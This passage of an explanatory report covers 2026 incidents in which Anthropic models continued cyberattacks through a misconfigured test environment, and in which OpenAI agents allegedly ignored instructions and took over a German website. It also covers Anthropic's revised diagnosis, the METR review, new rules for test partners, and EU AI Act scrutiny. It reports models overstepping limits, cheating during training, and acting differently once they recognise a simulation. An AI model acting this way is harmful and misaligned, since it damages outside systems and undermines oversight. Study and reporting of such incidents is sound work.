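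Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, and went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most replays from the same record. Anthropic had presented that decision in July as grounds for cautious optimism.

Anthropic now attributes the models' behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. It concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. It still thinks the incidents would not have happened without the misconfiguration that left the connection open. Sealing the environment would have been a sufficient remedy under the July explanation, but the September one also requires changes to training.

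The cause of the biased reasoning is still unknown. Anthropic found examples of it in training, but they did not become more common as training went on, whereas the cheating that OpenAI measured did. In a simulated version of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so their rates may not predict what they would do to real systems.

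METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, which can be extended. The agreement covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information, so its scope is wider than that of the OpenAI inquiry.

### Critics of Anthropic's account

Outside commentators disagree about what the September assessment changed. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes it as contradicting the explanation the company gave in July. That is fair about the models, but the facts about the open connection stayed the same.

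The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* emphasises the contractor's role more. The same partner built the environments for all four incidents, so the article describes a problem in the test supply chain rather than four separate model failures. This explains why the incidents look alike, but not why clues about authorisation restrained Opus 4.7 while clearer evidence of a real target barely affected Mythos 5.

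Anthropic's new rules for test partners deal with both problems. Partners must verify that an environment is sealed and that each task can be solved, and they must phrase limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone leaves a connection open, which would make the statement "You do not have internet access" false.

The Next Web also points out that reporting duties begin when a company knows about an incident, and that finding one can be very expensive. Few developers could search hundreds of millions of records, and even Anthropic did not find an incident from January until August. A law that requires prompt reports will therefore have little effect on companies that do not look for incidents.

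### Later findings and the European Commission

The Next Web mentions researchers who said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed. In September, The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that the European Commission was looking into an incident from May, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website. OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report. If the allegation is correct, the company had a serious warning well before June 27, and the inquiry's start date of June 26 left out an important part of the history.

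The Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2. By October 9 it had demanded information about the attacks from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use.

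The European Commission may open formal investigations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of December 4 that the Commission was preparing to open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

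The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were testing models internally or with a contractor. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures. The Commission could have a stronger argument that its rules apply if the incidents are attributed to how developers train and assess their models, rather than to a misconfigured test, which would be part of the exempt research.
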